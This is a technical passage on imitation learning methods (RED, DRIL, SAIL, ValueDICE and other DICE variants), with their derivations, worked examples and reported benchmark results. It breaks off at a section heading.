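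In hardware tests, a humanoid about 1.5 metres tall and weighing 42 kilograms walked, crawled, jumped, performed a flip on command and climbed stairs without sensing them. It also climbed onto a platform 0.56 metres high, although the one in the demonstration was 0.40 metres high. It got up after a hard push knocked it over, although it had trained only on getting up from the floor. For most of these skills, the task reward specified little more than the goal, and AMP did not learn them under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues also kept the discriminator's reward from going negative, because negative rewards can encourage a policy to end episodes early. The resulting bias towards survival is useful for a robot that must stay on its feet.

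## Building a fixed reward from where the expert has been: RED

GAIL's reward changes with every discriminator update, so the policy must keep adapting to it. Random expert distillation (RED) avoids this by computing a fixed reward from the demonstrations before the policy starts training. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise it. The drawback is that this reward depends on where the expert went but very little on how often it went there.

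### Measuring unfamiliarity with a random network

RED uses random network distillation to measure how much a state-action pair differs from the demonstrations. The technique was developed to encourage exploration by rewarding a learner for reaching unfamiliar states, but RED rewards familiar state-action pairs instead. The procedure has four steps.

1. Create a neural network with random weights and freeze it. This target network turns each state-action pair into a list of meaningless numbers.
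2. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce those numbers on the expert's pairs only.
3. For any new pair, compute the squared difference L(s, a) between the outputs of the two networks.
4. Give the learner the reward r(s, a) = exp(−σL(s, a)).

The predictor was trained on the expert's pairs, so its error there is small, but nothing has forced the two networks to agree elsewhere. With σ = 100, a pair with an error of 0.001 gets a reward of 0.90 and a pair with an error of 0.05 gets 0.007. With σ = 10 the second pair would get 0.61, and with σ = 1,000 even the first would get only 0.37. Wang and colleagues choose σ so that most of the expert's own pairs get a reward close to 1. This rules out values that are too large, but not tiny values, which give every pair a reward close to 1.

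A predictor that learned to copy the target perfectly would also make the reward useless, because the error would be zero everywhere. Wang and colleagues did not see this happen with standard gradient training.

### The kernel argument

The theoretical case for RED is that the predictor's error approximates a test for whether a pair lies in the expert's support. The exact test comes from kernel methods, which represent each pair x by a vector φ(x) in a space with very many dimensions. A kernel function k(x, y) gives the inner product of two such vectors. The span of the support's vectors is everything that scaling and adding them can produce. In a low-dimensional space the span would be useless as a test, since two arrows on a sheet of paper that point in different directions already span the whole sheet. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the (closed) span contains φ(x) only if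 x is in the support. If P is the projection onto the span, the remainder (I − P)φ(x) is therefore zero on the support and non-zero everywhere else.

Suppose the expert demonstrated only one pair, x₀, and every pair has similarity 1 to itself. The squared length of the remainder is then 1 − k(x, x₀)². It is 0 for x₀, 0.19 for a pair whose similarity to x₀ is 0.9, and 0.99 for a pair whose similarity is 0.1. With more demonstrations, the set of pairs that pass the test converges to the true support.

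To get from here to RED, draw a random function f from the same space and fit it on the expert's pairs. The smallest function that fits perfectly is Pf, and its error at a new pair is the inner product of f with (I − P)φ(x). This is zero on the support. Off the support it is usually non-zero, but it can vanish by bad luck if f happens to be perpendicular to the remainder. Averaging the squared error over many random functions removes the luck and gives

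⟨(I − P)φ(x), Σ (I − P)φ(x)⟩,

where Σ is the covariance of the random functions. If Σ is the identity, this is exactly the squared length of the remainder.

The guarantee does not hold for the neural version. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to draw random functions with the required covariance. RED also uses one network with several outputs instead of many separate functions, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the smallest fit. A pair far from anything the expert did could therefore have a low error and receive a high reward.

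*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) offers a different justification. It proves that, for infinitely wide networks, the expected error of random network distillation equals the variance of an ensemble, which measures how much networks trained on the same data from different random starts disagree about an input. A large error then means that the demonstrations do not determine the output for that input. The theorem does not restore the guarantee about the support, because it concerns uncertainty and real networks have finite width.

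### Support without frequency

Wang and colleagues motivate RED with the example of an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. If actions are discrete and the reward is 1 on the expert's support and 0 elsewhere, the best policy is to copy the expert exactly. With continuous actions, a learner would almost never choose the rewarded action by chance, so RED uses a smooth score that also rewards actions close to the expert's.

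The argument fails when the expert's actions vary. In the 80/20 two-action problem, both actions are in the expert's support, so an ideal support reward is 1 for each. A learner that reverses the proportions, or always takes the rarer action, gets as much reward as one that matches the expert. In practice, a predictor may fit common state-action pairs slightly better than rare ones, which would make the reward depend slightly on frequency, but RED does not control this effect.

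*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) shows how badly this can fail, using a short chain of states with the goal at the right-hand end. The demonstrator always moves right, except in the state just before the goal, where it steps left 10% of the time. Both moves appear in the demonstrations, so RED penalizes neither. A policy that always steps left from that state moves back and forth between two states and never reaches the goal, while one that steps left 20% of the time soon reaches it. Both policies stay on the support of the demonstrations, so with γ = 0.99 each gets a return of about 100 under RED's reward.

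Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that, with unlimited data, a highly random expert might take every action in every state, which would make RED's reward flat. They reply that behavioural cloning would succeed with that much data anyway, so nobody would need a reward. This is a fair answer for the extreme case, but Brantley and colleagues' example needs only enough data for an occasional mistake to appear, and many realistic sets of demonstrations are of that size. RED is therefore best suited to nearly deterministic experts.

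RED's reward is also always positive, so it shares the bias of GAIL's original reward towards long episodes.

### What the experiments support

The first test of RED was a one-step task. The state is a random number between −1 and 1, and the right action is its sign. From as few as five examples, RED recovered the correct reward almost perfectly and learned faster than GAIL, whose discriminator at first classifies all the learner's actions as wrong, including the good ones. The task suits RED, since the expert is deterministic and the learner's actions have no effect on later states.

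Wang and colleagues then used five simulated robots, with four demonstrations each. A year later, the same group returned to these tasks in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2020) and kept only every 20th step of each demonstration, as Ho and Ermon had done. The table gives the returns from both papers. The second paper reports the best of five training runs.

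| Task | RED, full data | GAIL, full data | RED, every 20th step | GAIL, every 20th step | Cloning, every 20th step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,626 | 3,614 | 1,057 | 3,827 | 312 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,072 (cloned start) | 4,516 | −0.2 | 4,605 | 1,892 |
| Reacher | −10.4 | −32.4 | −9.1 | −9.1 | −8.8 |
| Walker2d | 4,481 | 4,878 | 2,373 | 5,295 | 248 |
| Ant | 3,553 (cloned start) | 3,187 | 1,006 | 1,013 | 1,752 |

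With full demonstrations, RED does about as well as GAIL, and its scores vary less from episode to episode. On Walker2d the standard deviation was 21 for RED and 2,848 for GAIL. But on HalfCheetah and Ant, RED had to start from a policy already trained by cloning, while GAIL could start from a random one. The first paper gives no scores for cloning on these tasks, although cloning is most competitive with full trajectories. The results therefore don't show how much RED's reward added to the starting policy on HalfCheetah and Ant.

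Thinning the data hurts RED much more than GAIL, most of all on HalfCheetah. RED's support estimate depends on how well the samples cover the expert's behavior, so a state-action pair that falls between two widely spaced samples may look unfamiliar even though the expert passed through it.

The original paper's most striking result comes from a driving simulator. A person drove once down a straight track at about 100 km/h, avoiding obstacles placed at random in three lanes. Wang and colleagues initialised every method by behavioural cloning on this single demonstration, then measured how far each learned policy drove along the 7,485-unit track without a collision.

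| Method | Average of 5 runs | Best run | Terminal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 795 | 1,576 | not reported |
| Cloning | 1,033 | 1,956 | does not apply |
| Moment matching | 2,024 | 3,624 | not reported |
| Autoencoder | 4,378 | 7,485 | yes |
| RED | 4,825 | 7,485 | yes |

Moment matching compares average similarities between expert and learner pairs. In the autoencoder variant of RED, the network learns to reproduce its own input instead of a random network's output.

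The comparison appears to be unequal because Wang and colleagues name only RED and the autoencoder as using the terminal penalty (last column). This penalty is an extra negative reward for ending an episode in an unfamiliar situation, such as a crash. It applies when the reward at the final step falls below a set fraction of the average reward on the demonstrations. (The printed formula has a minus sign before that average, which would mean that the penalty never applied, so the sign is presumably a misprint.) Since the penalty directly discourages collisions and the score is the distance driven before a collision, some of the advantage over GAIL may come from the penalty. Wang and colleagues did not report a run of RED without it.

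The experiment does show that RED's reward and the penalty together improved greatly on the cloned starting policy. The reward was also close to zero in collisions and near-collisions, although nobody had labelled them as dangerous. By contrast, GAIL's policy often lost the ability to avoid an obstacle after its discriminator changed. The gap between RED and the autoencoder is small compared with their standard deviations of more than 1,500, so there is little evidence that the random target itself helps. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2023), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, later could not get RED to work with a modern off-policy algorithm.

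### Other rewards without a discriminator

Brantley and colleagues' disagreement-regularised imitation learning (DRIL) measures unfamiliarity by how much cloned policies disagree. It trains five policies, each on a random resample of the demonstrations. They tend to agree in states that the expert visited and to differ elsewhere. The reward is +1 if the variance of their predictions is below the 98th percentile of its values on the demonstrations, and −1 otherwise. DRIL alternates reinforcement learning on this reward with ordinary cloning updates. The reward pushes the learner back towards familiar states, and the cloning updates train it to imitate the expert there, so DRIL avoids the endless shuttling in the chain example.

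Brantley and colleagues proved that, with ideal optimisation and a policy class that can represent the expert, the gap between DRIL's performance and the expert's grows in proportion to κT, where T is the length of the task. The factor κ is small when the demonstrations cover the states a learner is likely to reach and the cloned policies disagree strongly everywhere else. On the problem Ross and Bagnell used to show that this gap grows quadratically with T for cloning, κ is at most about 12 for any T. The cloned policies have no data for one state in that problem, so the probability each gives to an action there is effectively a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, which has a variance of 1/12.

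Both parts of DRIL contribute. With three demonstrations of the video game Breakout, the full method scored 287, disagreement alone 78 and cloning alone 3. Using the raw variance as a penalty, so the reward was never positive, reduced the score to 71, possibly because the learner gained by ending the game early. *Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)* (2024) addresses this incentive by subtracting a running average, so the learner earns a positive reward whenever disagreement is below its recent level.

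Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, tested DRIL on a car-racing game with camera images. With one demonstration, DRIL beat the best cloned policy by 61% or 112%, depending on the expert. With 20 demonstrations, the difference was +6% or −7%. These figures come from the best point in each training run, chosen using the game's true score. By the end of training the policies were much worse, and the best one had fallen from 802 points to 218. For policies whose actions always stay within the permitted range, the reward was +1 at nearly every step, even when the car was driving badly or had left the track. There was only one training run per setting, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the decline by the end of training occurred with both kinds of expert and both kinds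 of policy.

Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) uses constant rewards instead of measuring unfamiliarity. As Arulkumaran and Lillrank describe it, SQIL labels every demonstrated step with a reward of 1 and every step of the learner's with 0, and trains on equal amounts of each. Reinforcement learning then assigns value to actions that lead back to demonstrated states. The average label for a state-action pair equals the output of GAIL's best discriminator, so SQIL takes frequency into account even though the individual labels are constant. However, the learner's steps still get 0 when they are as good as the expert's, and performance can collapse if training goes on too long.

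Primal Wasserstein imitation learning (PWIL) compares the expert's and learner's behaviour as if they were two piles of earth, measuring the least movement needed to turn one into the other. Finding this minimum requires the whole episode, so PWIL instead matches each step, as it happens, to the nearest demonstrated state-action pairs that are still unused, and gives a lower reward for a greater distance. Suppose the expert's ten recorded steps contain action a eight times and action b twice. A learner that takes a ten times matches perfectly for eight steps, but then has only the b's left to match and receives less reward for the last two. An ideal support reward would give full reward for all ten. However, PWIL's reward for a pair depends on what the learner did earlier in the episode, so unlike RED, it does not produce a reusable function of state and action.

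### Bringing the learner back in

RED's successors restore information about the learner. Support-weighted adversarial imitation learning (SAIL) multiplies RED's reward by the discriminator's output:

r(s, a) = exp(−σL(s, a)) × D(s, a).

Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so a state-action pair outside the expert's support gets a low reward if either factor is low. On the support, RED's factor is close to 1, and the discriminator adds the information RED lacks about how often the expert visits each pair.

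With thinned demonstrations, SAIL scored 4,176 on Ant, while GAIL with the same bounded reward scored 3,413. On Humanoid, the averages were close, at 10,590 for SAIL and 10,133 for GAIL, but the standard deviation was 52 for SAIL and 1,859 for GAIL because GAIL's robot occasionally fell over. Wang and colleagues also collected ten human demonstrations of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and changed the game so that episodes continued after a landing or a crash. SAIL scored 257, about the same as the human's 254, while RED scored −39. Two versions of GAIL scored 170 and −69, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about which was which. GAIL's lander sometimes hovered near the landing site to keep collecting reward. SAIL's lander also alternated between hovering and landing during training, so SAIL only partly removes the bias towards long episodes.

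A different problem is that RED offers little guidance to a learner that starts far from the expert. With σ = 100, errors of 0.05 and 0.10 earn 0.007 and 0.00005, both practically zero, so the learner can hardly tell which is better. This may be why RED needed a cloned start on HalfCheetah and Ant. Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, respond by training a second predictor on the learner's own data. In their experiments the reward is

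r = −0.8σ b(expert) + 0.2σ b(learner),

where each b measures how unfamiliar a pair is to the predictor in question. The first term attracts the learner to the expert's pairs, and the second pays it to leave places it already knows. This reward is also linear, so it continues to distinguish between bad and worse a long way from the demonstrations.

The new method uses several random target networks to estimate how often a pair has come up. Each update trains the predictor on one of them, chosen at random, so for a pair that has come up n times, the predictor ideally learns the average of n random draws. Suppose two targets output +1 and −1 for some pair. After one draw, the predictor's squared output is 1. After two draws, it is 1 or 0 with equal probability, or 0.5 on average, and after n draws it averages 1/n. The squared output therefore estimates how rare the pair is. Li and colleagues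 include the square root of this estimate in b with a weight of 0.1, alongside the ordinary prediction error.

Both predictors work on the internal representation of a world model, a network that learns to predict the consequences of actions. The learner also uses this model for planning. On six robot-arm tasks with 100 demonstrations each, the method succeeded 81% to 99% of the time, compared with 12% to 79% for IQ-MPC, an adversarial method that also uses a world model. In separate tests, removing the second predictor slowed learning on simple tasks and worsened results on complex ones. Computing the reward from raw observations failed entirely on high-dimensional tasks.

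These improvements give up the fixed reward that was RED's main attraction. The learner's predictor and the world model's representation both change throughout training, and the second term of the reward depends on one learner's history. To train a new policy later, a user would have to keep the world model's encoder and could sensibly reuse only the term for the expert.

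## Matching from recorded data without an explicit reward: ValueDICE

RED fixes the reward in advance, but the learner still has to practise in the environment to maximise it. ValueDICE uses no explicit reward and can in principle learn from the expert's recordings alone. It belongs to the DICE (distribution correction estimation) family of methods, which estimate ratios between occupancy measures from recorded data. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that they do this without access to the policy that produced the data.

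### Removing the learner's data from the objective

In the ValueDICE paper, Kostrikov and colleagues start from the reverse KL divergence, KL(L ‖ E), where L is the learner's occupancy measure and E the expert's. The obstacle is that it averages over L. GAIL estimates this average by collecting fresh data after every policy update, and Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) makes do with data from a mixture of earlier policies. To get rid of L, Kostrikov and colleagues first rewrite the divergence with the Donsker-Varadhan formula, in which g can be any function of state and action:

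KL(L ‖ E) = max over g of [Σ L(s, a) g(s, a) − log Σ E(s, a) exp(g(s, a))].

This holds because the bracket equals KL(L ‖ E) minus the KL divergence of L from a reweighted version of E, obtained by multiplying E by exp(g) and rescaling the result to sum to 1. A KL divergence is never negative, so the bracket is at most KL(L ‖ E), and it reaches that value when the reweighted distribution equals L. The best g is therefore log [L(s, a) / E(s, a)], plus any constant. In the two-action problem, with an 80/20 expert and a 50/50 learner, the best g is −0.47 for the first action and 0.92 for the second. The logarithm in the formula is then log 1 = 0, so the bracket equals the average of g over the learner's actions, which is 0.22, the reverse KL divergence found earlier.

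The formula still contains an average over L. Kostrikov and colleagues remove it with a substitution from DualDICE, an earlier method for evaluating a fixed policy from old data. They write g as the difference between a new function ν (the Greek letter nu) and its own discounted value one step later:

g(s, a) = ν(s, a) − Bν(s, a), where Bν(s, a) = γ × expected value of ν(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the state that follows s and a, and a′ is the action that the current policy chooses in s′. Now write out the average of g over the learner's occupancy measure, one time step at a time. It is (1 − γ) times the expected value of

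[ν(s₀, a₀) − γν(s₁, a₁)] + γ[ν(s₁, a₁) − γν(s₂, a₂)] + γ²[ν(s₂, a₂) − γν(s₃, a₃)] + …

Every term except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes to ν(s₀, a₀). The learner's whole future has dropped out, leaving only its first action. Changing the sign throughout gives the ValueDICE objective:

max over π, min over ν of [log Σ E(s, a) exp(ν(s, a) − Bν(s, a)) − (1 − γ) × expected value of ν(s₀, a₀)].

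Computing the ValueDICE objective requires recorded transitions (a state, the expert's action and the next state), some starting states, and the actions the current policy would choose in the next states and starting states. The policy never has to carry out those actions.

### A value function instead of a reward

When ν is optimal, it satisfies

ν(s, a) = log [L(s, a) / E(s, a)] + γ × expected value of ν(s′, a′).

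This is the Bellman equation, which defines a value function in reinforcement learning as the immediate amount plus the discounted value of what follows. The immediate amount here is a penalty, since it is positive wherever the learner goes more often than the expert. The function ν therefore adds up the future mismatch that an action leads to.

In the road example, the expert stays on road A with probability 0.9, the learner stays there with probability 0.5, and γ is 0.9.

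| State and action | log [L / E] | ν |
|---|---|---|
| On A, staying | −1.65 | 1.47 |
| On A, turning off | 0.55 | 5.47 |
| On B | 0.55 | 5.47 |

Every trip starts on A, where the learner picks each action half the time, so the starting-state term is 0.1 × (½ × 1.47 + ½ × 5.47) = 0.35. This equals the reverse KL divergence calculated earlier from two complete occupancy measures. Staying has the lower ν, so the policy update makes staying more likely, which is right because the expert stays 90% of the time. But the update has to be small. If the learner switched at once to the action with the lowest ν, it would always stay on A, and its divergence would rise from 0.35 to 0.75. ValueDICE therefore alternates small updates of its two networks, as GAIL does.

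In ValueDICE, ν replaces both GAIL's discriminator and the value function that a reinforcement learning algorithm would train on the discriminator's reward. The algorithm doesn't need an explicit reward, but one is still implicit, because −(ν − Bν) equals log [E / L] at the optimum. Like GAIL's log-ratio reward, this implicit reward approaches zero as the learner approaches the expert.

The policy update weights each recorded transition by exp(ν − Bν), which equals L / E at the optimum. In the road example, the weight is 0.19 for staying on A and 1.73 for everything else. These weights correct the expert's data so that it can be used in place of data from the learner, and this correction gives the family its name.

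### What the derivation assumes

Reweighting can only correct for differences within the recorded data, so Kostrikov and colleagues require log [L / E] to stay within fixed limits for every state and action. If the learner sometimes takes an action that the expert never takes, L / E is infinite there, and no recorded transition can represent it. This happens constantly with continuous actions, because a Gaussian policy gives some probability to every action, while a finite recording contains very few. In practice, the method relies on smooth networks to fill the gaps between recorded actions.

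Estimating the objective from small batches of data also introduces bias, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of logarithms. Suppose exp(ν − Bν) is 1 for half of the transitions and 3 for the other half. The correct value is log 2 = 0.69, but averaging over batches of one transition gives (log 1 + log 3)/2 = 0.55. Using a single sampled next state inside the exponential adds more bias. Kostrikov and colleagues tried a standard correction for the logarithm, found that it made almost no difference, and used the biased gradients.

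ValueDICE includes two more changes for small datasets. The first treats every recorded state as a starting state. Otherwise, with γ = 0.99, the 500th step of a trajectory would get less than 1% of the weight of the first step. The change is harmless in theory, because an expert should act well from any starting state.

The second change mixes in the learner's own experience. If R is the distribution of pairs in the replay buffer, ValueDICE compares

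(1 − α)L + αR with (1 − α)E + αR,

where α = 0.1. This gives ν some training data away from the demonstrations, from which the policy can learn to find its way back. Unlike DAC, ValueDICE adds the replay data to both sides of the comparison, so the two mixtures are equal only if L equals E.

Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) object in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* that the divergence between the mixtures is only a lower bound on 1 − α times the original divergence, so minimising it need not recover the expert. Their objection does not apply to an exact minimum, but it matters for approximate ones. Suppose an expert always chooses the first of two actions and a learner does so 90% of the time. The original reverse KL divergence is infinite, but with a replay buffer split evenly between the actions, the divergence between the mixtures is only 0.06. Mixing makes the problem well behaved,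 but it also greatly weakens the penalty for doing what the expert never does.

### The original experiments

Kostrikov and colleagues first tested ValueDICE in a small environment whose states form a ring, with two actions, moving clockwise and moving counter-clockwise. The demonstrations covered only states 0, 1 and 2, but ValueDICE learned to head for states 1 and 2 from any state and then alternate between them. Behavioural cloning could not have learned this because it had no data for the other states. In a second test, with an expert who acted partly at random, the true divergence fell during training.

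The first ring result almost certainly depended on interaction, so it does not show that ValueDICE can learn to recover from recordings alone. Without replay data, the objective contains the policy's actions only in recorded states and the states that directly follow them. Changing the action in any other state of the ring does not change the objective, so nothing would teach the policy to turn back from there. The transitions from those other states must have come from outside the recordings. The paper's standard algorithm collects such transitions by running the policy, although the description of the ring test does not mention this.

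The main comparison used robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine, with Ho and Ermon's demonstrations and ten random seeds per method. With one trajectory, ValueDICE matched or outperformed DAC on every robot except Walker2d, where it ended slightly lower, and cloning usually fell short of the expert. With ten trajectories, ValueDICE learned faster than DAC, but cloning also matched the expert. GAIL made no progress within the same number of environment steps. In a further test without environment interaction, ValueDICE still outperformed cloning when both learned from one trajectory.

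That last result was the most surprising, because it suggested that distribution matching could overcome the weakness of cloning without any practice in the environment.

### How much of this is behavioural cloning?

*Rethinking ValueDICE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that the offline result has a simpler explanation. Offline, ValueDICE has no information about states the expert did not visit, and cloning has the same limitation. The paper shows that the two methods can have the same solution.

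The clearest case is an environment with finitely many states and a discount of 0. The term Bν vanishes, and the objective for recorded data becomes

log [average of exp(ν(s, a)) over recorded pairs] − [average of ν(s, a₀) over recorded states],

where a is the expert's action and a₀ is the policy's. (The paper prints sums where the argument needs averages.) By the Donsker-Varadhan formula, the minimum over ν is minus the reverse KL divergence between two distributions: recorded states paired with the policy's actions, and recorded states paired with the expert's. The best possible value is zero, and a policy reaches it by choosing each action as often as the expert did in that state. This is exactly what cloning learns. Cloning minimises the forward KL divergence in each state and ValueDICE the reverse, but both are zero for the same policy.

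Li and colleagues also proved a result that takes the future into account, using a different measure of mismatch, which adds up the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's occupancy at each time step. Cloning's policy is the unique optimum under this measure, given one trajectory from a deterministic expert, a fixed episode length and a policy that acts at random in unvisited states. They expect, but did not prove, that ValueDICE with an ordinary discount reduces to cloning, and they conjecture that the same holds for other adversarial methods. The experiments support the claim about ValueDICE, since its training also reduces cloning's loss.

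Although ValueDICE and behavioural cloning are similar methods, ValueDICE performed better, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. Their cloned policies performed well early in training and then got worse. A small amount of weight decay prevented most of the decline, and cloning then nearly matched the expert from a single trajectory, as ValueDICE did. ValueDICE also had a regulariser on its policy network and performed poorly without it. Even with a discount of 0, which makes it ignore future steps, ValueDICE beat unregularised cloning.

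The design of the baseline also mattered. The cloned policy in the ValueDICE paper used shared layers to predict both an average action and the spread around it, and Li and colleagues found that this design performed very badly. Their own cloned policy predicted a single action. Kostrikov and colleagues regularised cloning and ValueDICE in the same way, so their comparison was fair in that respect, but it did not show what a well-designed cloned policy could achieve.

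The benchmark suits cloning because its robots move almost deterministically and start from a narrow range of positions. A clone that repeats the expert's first action arrives at the expert's second state, where it again has an example to follow, so errors have little chance to compound. More randomness or more varied starting positions would make the task much harder.

### Complete and thinned trajectories

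The favourable results for ValueDICE used complete trajectories. Thinned trajectories, like those in the original GAIL experiments, leave behavioural cloning without most of the expert's states to train on. Li and colleagues tested ValueDICE on ten trajectories thinned to one step in 20, with five random seeds. ValueDICE failed even though it could interact with the environment, while DAC still worked.

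With complete trajectories, by contrast, interaction hardly changed ValueDICE's learning curves, which casts doubt on its reputation for needing little interaction. Li and Xu, in *Rethinking ValueDice*, a blog version of the critique, say it needs about 50,000 environment steps, compared with 3 million for GAIL. If the policy learned mainly by copying complete trajectories, many of those 50,000 steps may have been unnecessary.

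Li and colleagues suspect an optimisation problem. When a network's training target depends on the network's own output, as it does for ν, the values can diverge. DAC reduces this risk with a target network, a slowly updated copy that supplies the targets, but ValueDICE has none. This explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues did not test it by adding a target network to ValueDICE. Thinning also violates the bounded-ratio condition, because any learner must pass through the 19 unrecorded steps between consecutive records. DAC's data has the same gaps, so the gaps cannot be the whole explanation.

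ValueDICE also appears sensitive to which algorithm produced the demonstrations. In *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)*, Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2021) trained it on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, with 20 trajectories from each of four reinforcement learning algorithms. It learned quickly from TRPO's demonstrations, like those in the original paper, and did worse with the other three. With one, it stopped improving after about 50,000 steps, well below the expert. The test covered only one robot, but it is another reason not to assume that the original results carry over to new data.

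### Repairs to the objective

SoftDICE, by Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, replaces the KL divergence with the earth-mover distance, which PWIL approximates. This distance is the largest gap between the expert's and the learner's averages of a function f, over all functions that don't change too steeply. The distance involves no logarithms or exponentials of averages, so small batches give unbiased gradients.

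SoftDICE also corrects the telescoping sum for episodes that end. If an episode stops at step T, a term proportional to γᵀ times the final value remains. With γ = 0.99, the factor γᵀ is 0.61 after 50 steps and practically zero after 1,000, so the error is worst early in training, when episodes are short because the robot soon falls over. SoftDICE sets the value after the end of an episode to zero. It also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random in the expert's states.

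SoftDICE matched the expert on three of four robots when trained offline on one trajectory. ValueDICE's performance dropped sharply during training on two of the robots, and every method fell short of the expert on Walker2d. Without the bonus for randomness, SoftDICE declined on Ant much as ValueDICE did, which again suggests that regularisation matters. Adding such a bonus to ValueDICE did not fix the problem, so the change of objective probably helped too. Cloning failed on every robot in this comparison, but the later results with weight decay suggest that this baseline was too weak. SoftDICE also learns nothing about states the expert did not visit when it trains only on the expert's data.

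Other methods try to avoid the contest between the policy and ν. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* keeps ValueDICE's procedure for finding ν but penalises the new policy for moving away from the old one. The ideal update is

new π(a | s) ∝ old π(a | s) × exp(−ν(s, a)).

In the road example, this raises the probability of staying on A from 0.5 to 0.98. The step overshoots the expert's 0.9, but the divergence still falls from 0.35 to 0.30. With an accurate ν, any policy that scores better on the penalised objective is guaranteed to lower the divergence, however large the step. The resulting offline algorithm, O-NAIL, outperformed ValueDICE in the paper's tests, but Arenz and Neumann caution that they did not design those tests to show a practical advantage. O-NAIL also needed a starting policy trained by behavioural cloning, and learned nothing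 when it started from a random policy with the same settings.

D2-Imitation replaces adversarial training with ordinary reinforcement learning on rewards of 1 and 0. A discriminator first learns to distinguish the expert's actions from random actions in the same states. It then sorts the learner's steps into two buffers. Steps that look sufficiently like the expert's get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Because the learner's own good steps also earn a reward, D2-Imitation is less prone to the collapse that can affect SQIL. The method requires interaction with the environment, and its theory assumes a deterministic expert.

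IQ-Learn (2021), short for inverse soft-Q learning, needs only one function, Q. It defines the policy directly from Q by making the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The value of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions, and Q(s, a) minus the expected value of γV(s′) serves as an implied reward. Training raises the implied reward on the expert's transitions, through a function φ that depends on the chosen divergence:

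max over Q of [average of φ(implied reward) over the expert's pairs − (1 − γ) × average of V(s₀)].

The last term comes from the same telescoping as in ValueDICE. With discrete actions, there is no separate policy to train. Continuous actions usually require a policy network, because the sum over actions becomes an integral that is hard to compute. The implied reward behaves differently from ValueDICE's. In the two-action problem, IQ-Learn's Q-values must differ by log 4 = 1.39 for its policy to choose 80/20, so a preference remains visible after training.

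### Adding imperfect recordings

None of these changes can tell an offline learner how to return from a state that its data do not contain. Additional recordings can, even if whoever made them performed poorly, since they show what happens after a mistake. DemoDICE combines a small set of expert demonstrations with a larger set of mixed quality. If U is the distribution of the larger set, it minimises

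KL(L ‖ E) + α KL(L ‖ U).

The second term keeps the learner close to the recorded data. DemoDICE solves for the occupancy measure, subject to the flow constraints, instead of optimising a policy against ν. For a given ν, an explicit formula gives the best weight for each recorded transition, so only ν remains to be trained. The weight grows exponentially with log [E / U] + γν(s′) − ν(s), so it favours transitions that resemble the expert's or lead back to the expert's states. The learner then clones the recorded actions using these weights.

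The penalty also pulls the learner towards the poorer behaviour. Suppose the expert splits its choices between two actions 80/20, and the split in the additional data is 20/80. With α = 1, the best compromise is 50/50, while with α = 0.1 it is 76/24, much closer to the expert.

SMODICE applies the same approach to states alone, comparing how often the expert and the learner visit each one. The demonstrations therefore don't need to include actions, which come from the additional recordings instead. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes a similar method that matches the expert's moves from one state to the next, again with a penalty for leaving the data. Both methods depend on the additional recordings containing the actions that lead from one expert state to another.

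### Recent DICE methods

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) changes how these methods use their data. Its learner has two experts, one fast but sometimes unsafe, the other safe but slow. Matching both would produce a compromise, as in the 50/50 example, so DexDICE matches the fast expert as closely as it can while staying within the safe expert's support. Like RED, it uses the support to decide where the learner may go, but the fast expert's data determine how often the learner goes to each place.

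A discriminator trained on the safe data and a large unlabelled set estimates the support. DexDICE sets the threshold to reject about 1% of the safe expert's pairs. Seo and colleagues tested it on 38 simulated tasks, using the unlabelled set and ten trajectories from each expert. They counted a method as safe on a task if its average cost stayed below a limit.

| Method | Tasks on which it was safe | Tasks on which it had the best return among safe methods (ties count) |
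|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 |
| DemoDICE adapted to use only the two experts' data | 32 | 9 |
| DemoDICE adapted to use all the data | 12 | 5 |
| Cloning the fast expert | 5 | 1 |

DexDICE was therefore no safer than the more cautious version of DemoDICE, but it gave up less performance. On a real wheeled robot trained from joystick recordings, DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials and never came dangerously close to an obstacle. DemoDICE reached the goal in eight, but ten trials are too few to establish a difference in success rates. Seo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an ideal policy within the estimated support has a high probability of never entering the unsafe region. The guarantee does not cover the policy that actually runs, because that policy is Gaussian and gives some probability to actions outside the support.

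DrilDICE, introduced by Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, is designed for recordings that contain states in the wrong proportions. Suppose the cameras in one room record more often than those in the next. The expert's actions are correct in both rooms, but a learner that matched the data would try to spend too long in the first. DrilDICE instead uses the DICE weights to find the distribution of states on which the current policy copies the expert worst, among those that satisfy the flow constraints and stay reasonably close to the data. It then trains the policy with extra weight on those states, so the policy learns to copy the expert's actions without having to reproduce the recorded proportions.

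## Choosing between these methods and copying the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning needs no simulator, discriminator or practice in the environment, so a user needs a reason to choose another method. The choice depends mostly on whether the learner can practise in the environment, how many demonstrations there are, how random the dynamics are, and whether the user wants a reward as well as a policy. A user who wants a reward can't use cloning or ValueDICE. For other users, the choice depends on how much performance cloning loses and whether practice can recover it.

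### How errors grow with the length of the task

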